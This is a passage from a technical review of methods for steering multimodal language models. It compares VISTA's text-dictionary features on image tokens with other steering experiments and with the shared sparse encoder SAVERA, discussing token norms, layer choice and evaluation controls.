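The effect of a strength of 10 depends on the token's norm. Suppose that the feature's direction has length 1 and is perpendicular to the token, and that the three additions in a Gemma model point the same way, for a total length of 30. Together they turn a token of norm 50 by 31 degrees, but a token of norm 1,000 by less than 2 degrees. Unlike ordinary training, VISTA's training favours image tokens with small norms. In every assistant that Li and colleagues analysed, image tokens still had much larger norms than text tokens after the projector.

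The ordinary projectors' scores fit this explanation. Krojer and colleagues found that DINOv2 produced larger norms than the other encoders they tested with all three language models, and that norms were especially large in Llama 3 8B. In Kravets and colleagues' ordinary assistants with Gemma 2 2B, DINOv2 responds less to steering than CLIP or I-JEPA. Their Llama assistants hardly respond with any encoder. This evidence is indirect because the norms and the scores come from different assistants.

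Other experiments show that text directions can work on ordinary image tokens. Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, showed PaliGemma 2 10B a plain yellow-orange picture. They took the direction for "red" from a Gemma Scope dictionary and added it to the image tokens at layer 20. As they increased the strength, the most likely colour word changed from yellow-orange to orange, whose probability peaked at a strength of 50, and then to red above 75. No one had trained this assistant to fit the dictionary, but the edit was much stronger than Kravets and colleagues' and came at a later layer.

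Gan and colleagues also tried to improve answers about spatial relations by adding averaged dictionary features to the image tokens. They used separate questions to choose the layer and strength for each assistant. Accuracy rose from 73.3% to 78.0% in Idefics3-8B and from 76.0% to 78.7% in PaliGemma 2 3B, and didn't change in the 10B version. The largest gain was only seven more correct answers out of 150, so this is weak evidence that the features help.

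They tried strengths from 10 to 60 in the PaliGemma models but only 0.2 to 1.2 in Idefics3, because its activations have much smaller norms. A strength of 10, the lowest they tried in PaliGemma, would be about eight times the highest they tried in Idefics3.

*Line of Sight*, however, found that text-derived directions did no better than random ones, though they weren't dictionary features. Whether ordinary image tokens respond to text features seems to depend on the assistant and the method, so VISTA's failed baselines don't establish a general rule.

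The choice of layers also matters, because the edits take place in the first two or three, where ordinary image tokens fit the dictionary worst and VISTA's training applies directly. It would be fairer to choose the edit strength and layers separately for each projector, using images outside the test set.

Even then, VISTA might have an advantage because it makes image tokens fit the dictionary in early layers, when changing them can still affect the answer. Ordinary image tokens in the frozen Gemma models fit only in later layers, by which point the assistant may have stopped using them.

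### The gains over other dictionaries

Kravets and colleagues also claim improvements of 35% on removal and 47% on replacement over the best vision-only methods. Those methods use dictionaries trained on CLIP's activations and steer their features before the image reaches the language model. The best of them scored 1.06 on removal and 0.99 on replacement, compared with VISTA's 1.43 and 1.46.

VISTA's scores in this comparison come from DINOv2, so the vision encoder differs as well as the method. With CLIP and the same language model, VISTA scored only 0.40 and 0.18, well below both vision-only methods. The comparison shows that VISTA with DINOv2 steers better than those systems, but not that text features are better for steering than visual ones. Testing that would require a dictionary trained on DINOv2's own activations.

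### What would show that the cat feature represents the cat?

A successful replacement shows that the language model responds to a text feature at an image position, but not that the image tokens already contained text features. In the early layers, a text activation still mostly reflects the word itself, so adding a strong "dog" direction may work much like inserting the word "dog" into the sequence. The replacement could then succeed even if the original image token represented the cat in some other way.

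A more precise test would remove only as much of the cat feature as the token contains:

$$x \leftarrow x - f_{\text{cat}}(x)\,v_{\text{cat}}$$

Here $f_{\text{cat}}(x)$ is the feature's strength according to the dictionary. If the strength is 4, subtracting a fixed 10 overshoots by 6 and pushes the token into a region that neither text nor pictures normally reach. Subtracting 4 removes the feature's contribution and leaves the rest of the token unchanged. If the assistant then no longer recognized the cat, but removing an equally strong, unrelated feature had no effect, the cat feature would be carrying the information about the cat. Several features may represent the cat together, so the test might have to remove them as a group.

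### Learning a shared dictionary instead

VISTA keeps the text dictionary fixed and changes the image tokens to fit it. *SAVERA* (Shen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead learns a new sparse encoder for images and text while training the connection between a frozen DINOv2 and a frozen Vicuna 7B. It trains only on captioned images.

The shared encoder has 16,384 features, and a penalty keeps about 64 of them active on average. Small trained layers convert DINOv2's patch vectors and Vicuna's layer-16 text activations to a common format before they enter the encoder. Another network then adapts the image features to language, and a decoder turns the result into the image tokens that Vicuna receives.

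Using one encoder doesn't by itself make feature 500 mean the same thing for pictures and text. Shen and colleagues therefore train the adapted features of each picture to match those of its caption. They also compare individual features across many pairs of pictures and captions. If $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between feature $i$ on the pictures and feature $j$ on the captions, part of the loss has the form

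$$a\sum_{i}(1 - r_{ii})^2 + b\sum_{i \neq j} r_{ij}^2$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fixed weights. This rewards each feature for responding to a picture and its caption alike, and different features for responding independently. On held-out pairs, the average correlation of a feature with itself across the two kinds of input was 0.56, compared with 0.15 without the alignment terms. Many features therefore still behave quite differently on pictures and text.

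The shared sparse encoder contributes little to caption quality. Replacing a conventional connector with it raised the CIDEr score from 0.456 to 0.462. The alignment terms raised the score to 0.501, and a module that recombines the original and adapted image features with the prompt raised it to 0.562. The complete system answered 82.9% of POPE's questions correctly, compared with 66.8% for a two-layer projector with the same caption training. VISTA's DINOv2 assistants scored between 76% and 84%, but they had visual instruction tuning and different language models, so these figures don't show which method is better.

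The methods differ more clearly in interpretation. SAVERA's features are new, so they lack the labels that made text dictionaries attractive. It uses one encoder for images and text but separate decoders, so a feature has one direction for image tokens and another for text. VISTA uses the same direction for both, so an experimenter can take a "dog" feature from text and add it to an image patch.

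SAVERA includes a control that the VISTA experiments lack. Shen and colleagues looked for image features whose activity correlates with a concept in text, then altered four of them at 128 patches. The captions mentioned the target object 5.1 percentage points more often, compared with 0.2 points for random features and 0.4 for features chosen from shuffled correlations. The effect is modest, but it depends on which features are altered.

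They also trained classifiers to recover visual information from the original image features and from the language-adapted ones. Accuracy on spatial relations fell from 76.1% with the original features to 65.5% with the adapted ones, and the object recognition score fell from 66.6% to 59.8%. The classifiers used a compressed version of the features, so some of the missing detail may still be present but harder to extract.

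VISTA could have a similar drawback, since it limits image tokens to what text features can express. The lower MME perception scores in all six Gemma assistants are consistent with this, though other effects of the constraint could also explain them. Training the same classifiers on image tokens from ordinary and constrained projectors would show whether fitting the text dictionary makes visual detail harder to recover.
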